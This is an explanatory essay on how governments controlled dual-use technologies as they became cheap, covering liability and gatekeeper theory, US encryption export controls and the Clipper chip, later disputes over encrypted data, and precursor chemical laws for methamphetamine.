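# How governments responded when dangerous technologies became cheap and widely available

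## Where a dangerous technology can be controlled, and why falling cost matters

Dual-use technologies have both legitimate and harmful uses. Encryption protects bank transfers and also hides criminals' messages. A small drone can survey a roof or carry a bomb. Governments usually want to keep the harmful uses rare without losing the useful ones. The simplest way is producer control, which means licensing or restricting those who make the technology.

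Producer control depends on a technology being expensive or difficult enough to make that few organisations make it. When the cost falls far enough, that is no longer true. This happened to strong cryptography from the 1970s on, and later, in different ways, to hacking tools, home-built guns, drones, DNA synthesis and AI models. Each time, governments had to look for somewhere other than the producer to apply rules.

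### The control points

A control point is the step, from making a technology to doing harm with it, where a rule applies. The table lists eight, with a familiar example of each.

| Control point | What the rule governs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who may make the thing | A distillery needs a licence to make spirits |
| Seller | Who may supply it, and to whom | A pharmacist hands over strong painkillers only against a prescription |
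| Material | An ingredient | Tax authorities dye untaxed farm diesel so that inspectors can spot it in a car's tank |
| Component | A part that the finished thing needs | A car's chassis carries an identification number, which helps police trace a stolen car |
| Machine | The equipment that makes the thing or does the work | Lorries in the European Union carry a device that limits their speed |
| Information | Designs, instructions or software | An examination board keeps its papers sealed until the morning of the exam |
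| Operator | Who may use the thing | A driver needs a driving licence |
| Use | What people do with it | Drivers must keep to the speed limit |

The order is rough and suits factory products best. Once people can make the technology at home, the maker and the user are the same person, and the four middle rows of the table list what that person still has to get from others. Some of those items are chokepoints, meaning control points that most users must pass through and few firms operate. A government that has lost control of the producers will usually want to find a chokepoint.

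Large passenger jets show why producer control is attractive where it works. A handful of firms build them, in factories that nobody could hide. One approved design covers thousands of aircraft, so a modest number of inspectors can oversee them. Manufacturers have strong reasons to cooperate because they have a lot of money to lose and cannot sell their planes without certification.

Suppose instead that fifty thousand people, unknown to officials, can make the dangerous thing in a garage. Inspecting each of them monthly would take 600,000 visits a year, compared with sixty for five factories. Hobbyists with no customers do not depend on a certificate, and most of those who apply for a licence anyway would never have hurt anybody.

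Digital copying is harder still to control, because a garage workshop needs new materials for every item and a computer file does not. The internet-law scholar Zittrain (2006) described the effect on copyright in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. Before modems, large-scale infringement required a business, because copying and distribution took real investment. The internet let friends and strangers produce the same volume of infringement through small favours. In 1997 the US Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act, which allowed prosecutors to charge individuals who wilfully shared copyrighted works even if they sought no profit. Congress did not give enforcement enough money or priority, and infringement did not fall back to its level before the networks.

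### Rules before harm and liability after it

That law relied on punishing people after the event. The alternative is to act beforehand, through licences (permission to make, sell or use something), bans, or screening (checking a buyer or an order before supplying it). After harm, the state can punish the wrongdoer and the victim can sue for compensation, which lawyers call liability. Criminal courts, as well as regulators, can enforce controls that apply before harm, such as a law against possessing a tool.

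According to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), whether liability or regulation works better depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to rely on liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a man felling a tree in his backyard, near his neighbour's garage. No regulator could know as much about that tree as he does, so it makes sense to let him decide how careful to be and make him pay if he is wrong. This advantage is smaller when the danger is common knowledge, as with driving fast past a school, and regulators may know more when judging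 the risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

The next two considerations, payment and suit, fit into a short formula. Let x be what a person spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society would like the person to choose the x that makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. A person who fears only a lawsuit minimises something else:

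x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that a suit follows the harm, y is what the person owns, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and those assets, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose an accident would cause $1 million of harm. A manufacturer with ample assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued would expect to pay $900,000 for it. A hobbyist with $20,000 and a 10 percent chance of being sued would expect to pay $2,000, one five-hundredth of the harm.

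This is the clearest reason that falling cost matters. When a technology gets cheaper, people with fewer assets can get it, so y falls. More people in more places have it, with fewer records of who has what, so q tends to fall as well, but h does not necessarily fall.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes the "disappearing defendant", who never comes to court, from the "judgment proof" one, who comes but cannot pay. The two problems have different remedies. Registration or a serial number may help to find a disappearing defendant, but it does not help when the defendant cannot pay. Compulsory insurance or prison might help in that case.

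A rule imposed before harm occurs avoids both problems, but Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see each person's circumstances and so must set one standard for everybody, based on the average risk. Low-risk people then spend too much on care and high-risk people too little. In his example, the possible harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than the uniform standard when people have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65 percent chance. The uniform standard works better when they have $60,000 and a 50 percent chance.

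Dual-use technologies seem hard to control through either safety standards or lawsuits. Almost all users pose very little risk and a few pose an enormous one, so a standard designed for the average user suits hardly anyone, and lawsuits may not reach the few who are dangerous. A regulator would do better to treat users differently according to their risk, but that requires someone who can check them.

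Administrative cost, the last of the four, also favours liability, because courts act only after harm has happened, while regulators must check people who will never cause any. Shavell (2012) later argued that this gives the negligence rule, under which people pay only for failing to take proper care, a built-in advantage in enforcement cost, and that it helps explain why courts examine behaviour in more detail than inspectors do. The gap can be very wide for a cheap technology, since screening a million buyers to find ten dangerous ones means checking 999,990 harmless people.

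Shavell concluded that societies have, broadly, chosen sensibly in using liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. Lawsuits deter such hazards less well because a dam collapse can cost more than its owner possesses, and a case of lung cancer may be impossible to trace to one workplace. In Shavell's model, it is often best to use both liability and regulation, with a regulatory minimum lower than regulation alone would require, because the threat of a suit leads riskier parties to take more care than the minimum. When that threat is weak enough, combining the two has no advantage and regulation should be used alone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer add a reason to let regulation replace lawsuits in some circumstances. Courts and regulators both make mistakes about which precautions were worth taking, and shielding firms from suits may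 be efficient where an activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm expected from too little care.

This theory is about accidents, where people choose how much care to take, so it does not describe someone who intends harm. Criminal punishment can deter some people whom damages cannot, because a person without money can still go to prison. But it depends on catching them, and it does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

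### Gatekeepers

If a government can't reach the wrongdoer, it can turn to the people whose help the wrongdoer needs. The standard analysis of this strategy is *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Kraakman (1986). Gatekeeper liability falls on private parties who did not commit the misconduct but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman was thinking mainly of accountants and lawyers, whose clients could not easily commit certain frauds without a professional's signature.

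He did not think that the mere ability to help was reason enough to make someone responsible. Zittrain reproduces his four conditions, and the pharmacist from the table shows what each one demands:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it. People who forge prescriptions for painkillers may be addicted or hard to trace.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak. A pharmacist earns money on every sale.
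- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers. The pharmacist's refusal achieves little if a website will post the same pills.
- The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Checking a prescription takes a few minutes.

Cheap technology makes the first condition, that direct deterrence fails, easier to meet. *Individuals as Gatekeepers* (Hu 2021) lists the circumstances in which it fails: nobody can identify or find the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer has few assets or cannot make a self-interested decision, or the wrongdoer lives abroad, perhaps in a country with no extradition treaty. These circumstances become more common as a technology spreads. But the spread also multiplies suppliers, and then the third condition fails. A good gatekeeper therefore has to control a chokepoint, something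 that few suppliers provide even as the rest of the technology gets cheaper.

Kraakman distinguished between gatekeepers who act as bouncers, chaperones and whistleblowers. Bouncers, such as pharmacists, turn away customers on simple grounds. Chaperones know a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. An accountant who has had the same client for twenty years is closer to a chaperone than a bouncer. Whistleblowers alert the authorities. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examined a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels to make more use of whistleblowing, on the model of the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report clients they suspected of wrongdoing, but would not have to obstruct them. This is less demanding for a firm than refusing business, but it prevents less by itself because someone still has to act on the report.

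Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper who fears a penalty will treat honest customers with suspicion too. Badly drafted duties can even discourage gatekeeping. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the strict standard of a publisher for a defamatory message on one of its boards, largely because Prodigy screened its boards for objectionable material. Four years earlier, a court had treated its rival CompuServe as a passive distributor, and CompuServe had escaped liability. Zittrain recounts that the Prodigy court acknowledged the company might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the decision by statute the next year.

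Using private firms as gatekeepers also has a political drawback. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo examines how regulators require some firms to inspect and discipline the companies those firms deal with. He sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but one that risks creating "unaccountable authority" if badly designed. A company that turns away a customer may not have to give reasons or face an appeal, as a public agency usually must when it refuses a licence.

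Gatekeepers can also disappear. The newer file-sharing networks that Zittrain described often had no central website for a court to shut down, and he judged that the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a file-sharing company, had no practical effect on the spread of such software. He expected the pressure to move to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or alter after users had obtained them. This would move control to the machine, in the terms of the table, and apply an idea that Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had set out in the late 1990s. Lessig argued that people built the technology and so can change it, and that a rule built into a device or program may work where a rule addressed to its users does not. He also worried that overeager regulators would damage legitimate uses.

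### Borders, leakage and what people already own

Export control requires government permission before an item, software or technical knowledge goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. It can apply to almost any row of the table, from a chemical to a set of drawings. Under US rules, an engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office may need a licence. Export control works best on bulky goods that few countries make. Customs officers can find a crate more easily than a computer file, and if firms abroad sell an equivalent product, the exporting country loses sales and gains little security.

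Leakage is the share of harmful attempts that a control fails to stop, and no control reduces it to zero. If a hundred people try to buy something to do harm and twenty succeed by any route, leakage is 20 percent. The twenty include anyone whom one shop refused but another served. A government can accept more leakage when each successful attempt does less harm, so 20 percent might be a good result against petty fraud but disastrous against a contagious pathogen.

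Leakage is also hard to measure. Nobody sees the attempts that people abandoned when they heard about the rule, and a count of refused sales includes harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. Better evidence comes from test purchases, in which inspectors pose as buyers, or from changes in the harm. But the harm can change for unrelated reasons, so a fall after a new law is weaker evidence than it looks.

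Finally, most rules apply only to what people make or buy after the rules take effect. They don't cover the installed base, which is the machines, parts or copies people already have. A law that requires seat belts in new cars doesn't change the old ones, so it reaches full effect only when those have been scrapped, which takes a decade or two. How quickly the installed base shrinks depends heavily on the control point. People use up chemicals, so restricting an ingredient can have an effect within months. Machines last for years, and guns for generations. Files don't wear out, and their owners can make more copies. When a market is growing fast, each year of delay adds many more items that the eventual rule won't cover.

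These questions therefore apply to any technology that has become cheap. Where did the government first apply control? Where did control move, and what forced the move? Did officials or companies then have to monitor a few manufacturers, thousands of shops, or every owner? What happened to the harm afterwards, and how much evasion did the government tolerate?

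## Strong cryptography, 1976 to 2000: export licences, key escrow and their abandonment

Until the 1970s, the most advanced ciphers in the United States belonged to soldiers, diplomats and spies. Few people worked on cryptography outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the government's codes and breaks other people's. There were few explicit controls on encryption because hardly anyone outside government used it regularly (Foley 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*).

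Old ciphers were also awkward for ordinary people because sender and recipient needed the same secret key, the string of digits that scrambles and unscrambles a message, and somebody had to deliver it safely first. A thousand people who all want to write to one another privately need 499,500 keys. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, described public-key cryptography, which removes the need to deliver a secret key. Each person makes a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. The thousand people now need only a thousand pairs, and strangers can correspond securely without meeting. A year later three mathematicians at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, turned the idea into a working system called RSA.

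The government itself helped spread conventional ciphers. In 1977 it issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data and for business. The NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES by 1986, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Foreign firms could read the standard too, and built their own versions.

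Cheap personal computers then made encryption widely available. Unlike a factory-built cipher machine, an encryption program runs on a computer its user already owns, and it can be copied for free. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave individuals public-key encryption for files and e-mail.

### From research papers to exports

The NSA first tried to control information. In the late 1970s one of its employees warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group might break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, and later lifted it. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly that he worried the government had too little power over such work. But by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules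 to publications was unconstitutional.

Inman settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication. They had submitted 25 papers by 1982, without mishap, and the National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had asked for only a few changes since the arrangement began.

Products were easier to control than papers. US law put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The NSA advised on each application. By the early 1990s, officials usually refused to license software with keys longer than 40 bits, though they were more lenient with products that protected financial data.

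A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one, and will on average find the right one halfway through. The figures in the table are for a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
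| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

An agency with a thousand such machines would need about a second to break a 40-bit key and 20 hours to break a 56-bit key, but breaking a 128-bit key would still be impractical. The 40-bit limit therefore let companies sell foreigners encryption that would keep out a casual snooper but not the NSA.

The export rules never prohibited Americans from using or selling strong encryption at home, but they still affected the domestic market. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that maintaining two versions of every program was expensive, so many companies produced only the weak one. In practice, the rules controlled a small number of large software producers and were enforced at the border.

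If its former general counsel Stewart Baker is right, the NSA expected quite a lot of leakage. Jarvis and Martin interviewed him and ten other participants in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He said the agency would happily have accepted a deal in which no company making more than $10 million a year wrote encryption software. It assumed that criminals and hobbyists would write their own and make mistakes it could exploit. The agency wanted to keep good encryption out of the products that everybody bought.

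### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES, the first such device to be marketed by a major corporation. The FBI was alarmed and wanted a ban on encryption that its agents could not decrypt in real time. A classified report from that year, which Jarvis and Martin quote, warned that unregulated use of strong cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities".

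The White House chose something milder. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a component that manufacturers could put in telephones, and with it a system of key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of each chip's key. A call and a wiretap would go like this:

1. The two telephones agree on a fresh key for the call, and the chips encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher.
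2. Each chip also transmits a Law Enforcement Access Field. This contains the key for the call, locked under the chip's own permanent key, along with the chip's serial number.
3. Officers with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and read the serial number.
4. They take the number to two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury. Each holds half of that chip's permanent key, so that neither can listen alone.
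5. The officers combine the halves, unlock the key for the call and decrypt the conversation.

In the terms of the opening table, control had moved from the producer to a component. Clipper had one supplier, so it would have been an excellent chokepoint if people had needed to buy it, but adoption was voluntary. Officials hoped that large government orders would make it the market standard.

Skipjack itself was strong. A review panel that included the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, Clipper's best-known academic defender, estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack by trying every key to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The cost of computing would therefore have to halve 24 times, which takes 36 years if it halves every 18 months.

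Critics objected to the arrangements around the cipher. Diffie complained that escrow brought back the trusted third party that public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Others objected that the algorithm was secret, the chip was expensive and the government held the keys. Only two of the 320 comments that the standards institute received were favourable. Twenty-six large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, issued a statement criticising the plan, although AT&T agreed to put the chip in its telephone. Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which US agents held the keys. The government still adopted the standard in February 1994.

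A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the access mechanism. A receiving chip accepted any access field with a valid checksum, and the checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A determined user could therefore find a meaningless field that passed. The call would still be encrypted with the NSA's strong cipher, but officers with a court order and both halves of the key could not decrypt it.

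Kehl and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of Blaze's discovery when they call it the "final death blow". His trick took effort that few callers would have made, and a repaired chip could have used a longer checksum. Jarvis and Martin note that none of their interviewees thought it decisive, and that the government kept pursuing escrow until 1997. Clipper's more basic problem was that private customers did not want it. The policy did better where the government was the customer. In 1995 the Defense Department specified a related escrow device, a smart card called Fortezza, in an order for 750,000 units.

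### Paying companies to hold the keys

After Clipper the administration stopped insisting on its own chip and cipher. From 1995 it proposed letting companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if a certified private agent held copies of the keys. The government was trying to recruit gatekeepers by offering export licences in return. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered better terms. For two years, firms could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they promised to develop "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Licences would last six months at a time, so a firm that made no progress could lose its permission to export.

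Eleven companies, including IBM and Apple, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than fifty eventually joined. It is hard to tell how many were committed to it. Jim Bidzos, head of the company that sold RSA, was a member, but less than a year later he wrote in *The New York Times* that the plan resembled handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He told Jarvis and Martin that some members had not wanted to say no.

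The scheme also needed other governments' support, since a German bank was unlikely to buy software if an American agent held the keys. In 1997 the OECD, a group of rich democracies, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. That May, eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, published a study of what a universal system would involve. They concluded that building one was beyond the field's current competence and would make everyone's encryption more expensive and less secure, since a store of keys to millions of people's messages would be an attractive target for theft.

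### PGP, printed code and the courts

While officials negotiated with companies, they were also applying the export rules to individuals who had no product to license. Zimmermann said that he had shared PGP only with fellow Americans, but it reached the internet and spread abroad at once. US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, and it lasted three years. In 1996 prosecutors in California announced, without giving a reason, that they would bring no charges, so no court ever decided whether putting a program on an American website counted as exporting it.

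In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code (the human-readable text of a program) printed in the back. Officials allowed him to export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could type the code in from the book, which had already sold some 1,500 copies overseas. Karn sued, but a judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996, calling the matter a political question.

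MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the software from them. The US government did not prosecute anyone for it.

Two other plaintiffs got further than Karn with the argument that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Their cases achieved less in court than people often claim when they cite them as the victories that ended the controls.

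Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, a tool for checking that data has not changed, into an encryption method. Hash functions could be exported freely, but encryption required a licence. Bernstein sued the government in 1995. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that source code counted as speech. She later held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, and that it was unconstitutional because it set no deadline for decisions and provided no judicial review. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the replacement rules, but the government obtained a stay of her order while it appealed.

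A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The panel's opinion is the most famous ruling of the dispute, but it is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it at the end of September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

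Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules because he wanted to teach a class that included foreign students how a simple encryption program worked. A district court ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This holding still binds federal courts in four states. But the court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for a judge to consider the revised version. It also accepted that the government may regulate what code does as well as what it expresses. The Third Circuit has since faced the same question about files for 3D-printed guns, and AI model weights raise it again.

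### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed its controls over a little more than three years. An executive order of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the dual-use list run by the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting exports, but most products still needed a licence. In September 1998 Gore freed 56-bit products from licensing and dropped the demand for key-recovery plans. This conceded less than it seemed to, because two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would end nearly all limits on retail products of any key length, and the new regulations followed in January 2000.

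Jarvis and Martin concluded that, at least for key escrow, the pressure that mattered most was industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told them that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning and several others agreed. McConnell also said that the court cases were never mentioned as material to the policy in briefings to the president. The main dissenter was Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, who thought the rulings and the wider public anger over privacy had ended key escrow.

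Eleven people are a small sample, they were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and lobbyists are inclined to believe that lobbying works. But McConnell was in a position to know, and the timing fits, since escrow was fading by late 1997, when only trial courts had ruled against the government.

The size of the commercial loss is much less certain than its influence. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate was. Baker said nobody examined the industry's claim closely, since "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

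Foreign supply is better documented, and it made the industry's argument persuasive. An industry survey in 1993 counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with average quality comparable to that of US products. Foreign buyers who would once have gone without when a licence was refused now went to a Swiss or Israeli firm. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, concluded that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for the United States that they bought an American product than one the US government knew nothing about.

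This evidence doesn't settle why the export controls fell in 1999, because the interviews mostly concern escrow. By then the Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein, and a bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. The government had good reason to change the rules before judges or Congress did. Judging by the dates, the courts probably did more to end the export controls than to end escrow. PGP seems to have had the smallest direct effect. It was too hard for most people to use, and McConnell remembered it as "background noise".

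### The rules that stayed and the ciphers that stayed

The government kept some controls. From January 2000, after one technical review, a company could sell retail encryption almost anywhere except to countries under US sanctions. Sales of some other products to foreign governments still needed a licence. Publishing source code online had once required permission, but now people only had to send the Commerce Department the web address or a copy. In 2021 the department dropped that requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

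The weak ciphers remained in software after the policy that produced them ended. Web servers and browsers of the 1990s had to support export-grade encryption so that American and foreign machines could communicate, and many programmers never removed it. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into using a 512-bit RSA key, the old export grade. (RSA keys are large numbers that an attacker has to factor, so their lengths are not comparable with those in the table.) By 2015 anyone could break such a key within hours and then read passwords sent over the connection. The flaw had exposed traffic between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions, for more than a decade. In May another team described Logjam, which forced a similar downgrade on a different method of agreeing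 keys.

This installed-base problem was unusual because the rule itself had created millions of defective copies, and repealing it did not repair them. Many of the people at risk in 2015 were Americans, whose security the export limit was never meant to weaken.

### Access to messages after 2000

The FBI's fears were premature in the 1990s. Denning later conceded that the bureau had not been having much trouble with encryption when the escrow effort began. Trouble did not follow quickly after the controls ended, either. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* describes encryption as effectively a non-issue for wiretaps as late as 2010. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) reports that federal judges authorised 1,403 wiretaps in 2015. Investigators encountered encryption in six and failed to break it in four of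 those. An FBI official admitted in a debate that year that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015).

Encryption wholly or partly defeated about 31 percent of federal wiretaps in 2025, up from 0.3 percent ten years earlier. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's administration, reported 873 federal wiretaps for the year. Investigators encountered encryption in 296 of them and could not read 269. State judges authorised another 862 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 229 of those and could not read 217.

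| | Federal wiretaps authorised | Encryption met | Not decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,403 | 6 | 4 |
| 2025 | 873 | 296 | 269 |

These figures leave out foreign-intelligence surveillance and locked telephones. An investigator who cannot read some messages on a tap may still get useful evidence from the rest. The figures may also understate the problem. State and federal wiretaps fell from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025, and one possible reason is that police no longer apply for taps they expect to be unreadable.

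In 2014, fourteen years after strong encryption became legal to export, Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, and large messaging services were doing the same for messages. People no longer needed technical skill to use encryption, or even to know that it existed. Baker and his colleagues had worried about this in the 1990s, and on that point they were right. They could not prevent it, but the controls, and early software that was hard to use, may have delayed it.

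After losing control of encryption products, investigators looked for other ways to get access to communications. Congress had already ruled out forcing telephone carriers to decrypt all their customers' messages. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required carriers to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but they had to decrypt a message only if they had supplied the encryption and held the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes repeated proposals to extend the law to other services or to require companies to keep the ability to decrypt.

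In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents describing Bullrun, the agency's secret programme to defeat common internet encryption by hacking, using brute computing power and planting weaknesses in commercial products and standards. According to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, by 2006 the agency had got into the protected networks of three foreign airlines and one foreign government's nuclear department, among others. Jarvis and Martin suggest that losing the public argument over escrow may have pushed the agency towards covert methods. If so, the defeat of escrow, which involved court orders and two key-holders, led to surveillance with much less outside scrutiny.

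Police turned to getting into the devices themselves. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock the iPhone of a terrorist who took part in the San Bernardino shooting. Before any final ruling, the bureau reportedly got in through a technical flaw with a third party's help. This kind of hacking leaves other people's encryption intact and is hard to use on everyone because each target takes effort. But it gives the government a reason to keep quiet about flaws that criminals might also find. Nobody outside government knows how common it is. US courts will start counting wiretaps that use hacking tools in their report for 2028, due in 2029, according to SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026). That count will omit hacking to copy stored data.

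Britain has again turned to companies for access to encrypted data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 the home secretary can give a firm a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In January 2025 Apple received a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a lawful order. Apple withdrew the feature from British users the following month. It also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

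The first notice also covered Americans' data, and the Trump administration objected. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice. Within weeks the *Financial Times* reported a new order, which The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* describes as limited to British customers. Apple's first claim lapsed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

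For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ended that on 19 November 2026 by ruling that the government had not shown how confirmation would damage national security. They have yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple disputes that the Act gives ministers any power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

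The British government says it is asking Apple for nothing new. A spokesperson told the journalist Alexander Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). This fairly describes ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple holds. For accounts with the stronger encryption feature, Apple could comply only by holding keys it designed its system never to have, which is close to what Clipper's opponents rejected in 1993.

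Leahy's question of whether criminals would use a product that the police can open applies here too. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that access existed. Many people never change a default setting, and criminals may be no different. If that is right, a government could still catch many offenders by controlling a few very large companies, even though free alternatives exist. Careful offenders would escape, and they may be the ones the government most wants to catch. The harm would fall on every other customer, as it already does in Britain, where new users still cannot turn the feature on.

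## Precursor chemicals for drugs and explosives, 1988 to 2026: controlling the ingredients

Unlike encryption software, illegal drugs and homemade explosives require raw materials. A methamphetamine laboratory can fit in a kitchen, and the police may learn of it only when it catches fire or a neighbour complains, but its operator has to keep buying ingredients from suppliers.

Some of these ingredients are precursors, which become part of the finished drug. Others, known as essential chemicals, are used to make it but do not end up in it. The main precursors of methamphetamine are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ordinary cold remedies. The drug's other ingredients are widely available and have many substitutes. As Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, making either precursor takes a complex, large-scale industrial process,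 so production is concentrated. Most of the thousands of people who could make methamphetamine therefore depended on the same few factories.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recognised this chokepoint in the 1980s. Gene Haislip, the official who proposed controlling chemicals, told PBS that he first had the cocaine trade in mind, then realised the same law could cover methamphetamine laboratories.

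### Five laws and the gaps they left

The 1988 act required suppliers to keep records of sales, report suspicious ones and give notice of imports and exports. It also allowed the DEA to stop shipments. But makers of cold remedies lobbied hard, and Congress exempted tablets and capsules. According to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, agents found ephedrine tablets at a drug laboratory within a month of the law's enactment. One mail-order firm in Pittsburgh supplied more than 9,000 pounds of the tablets to a criminal group in California.

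Congress closed that gap in 1993 and others later.

| Law | What it controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, 1988 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Tablets and capsules |
| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, 1993 | Tablets containing only ephedrine; distributors had to register with the DEA | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, 1996 | Sales of medicines above 24 grams of the precursor | Blister packs |
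| Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act, 2000 | The same sales, above 9 grams | Blister packs |
| Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, 2005 | Every retail sale | Methamphetamine made abroad |

Dobkin and colleagues recount that illegal drug makers responded to each of the first four laws by switching to a source that the law did not cover. As a result, controls moved down the supply chain, from a few bulk traders to every shop that sold cold medicine.

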